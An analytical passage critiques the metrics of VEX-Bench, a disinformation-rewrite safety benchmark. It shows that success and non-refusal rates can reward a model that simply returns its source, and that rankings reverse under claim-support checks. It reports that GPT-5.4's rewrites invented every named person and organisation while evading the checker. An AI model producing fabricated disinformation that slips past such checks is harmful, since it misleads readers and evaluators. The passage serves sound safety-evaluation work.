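A model that always returned the source article in the required format would have an SR and NR of 100%. A judge might give a well-sourced news report the top rating of 5 for checkability, source credibility and resemblance to journalism, 2 for verification cost and 1 for harm. On VEX-Bench's scale, where a rating of 1 counts as 0 and a rating of 5 as 1, these ratings would average 0.65, giving the model a score of 65. The highest-scoring generation method in the rewrite task scored 65.4. The required format also includes fields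 for the false claim and the changes made, but SR and NR do not depend on whether those fields match the article.

Huang and colleagues' separate web checks show some of the difference. Their automated agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the source articles. This share was 14 to 71 percentage points lower in the rewrites counted as valid and non-refused, depending on the generation method.

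The methods with the highest non-refusal rates (NR) did not change the most content. One had an NR of 98.1%, but its rewrites lost only 17.4 points of claim support. Another had an NR of 47.4%, but its rewrites lost 71.0 points. If a refusal counts as no change, the first method removed an average of about 17 points of support per request and the second about 34. The first method looks about twice as effective by NR, but about half as effective by support lost per request.

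Rankings of models can reverse in the same way. With one generation method, GPT-5.4 had an NR of 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 80%, so GPT-5.4 appears more willing to produce disinformation. But the agent found support for every claim it checked in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 4.1 percentage points more than in the source articles. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's rewrites, the share of supported claims fell by 43.1 percentage points.

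GPT-5.4 had clearly changed its source articles, but the changes did not show up as unsupported claims. When the agent also checked whether the people, organisations, publications and contact details named in each article were real, the source articles scored 100% and GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0%.

Claim support is an imperfect substitute for comparing a rewrite with its source. It can fall because the rewrite adds true details that the agent cannot find online, and it can stay high when the rewrite misleads by omission. A safety test could avoid both problems by counting a rewrite as successful only if it contradicts the source on an important fact or omits one that would change what readers conclude.
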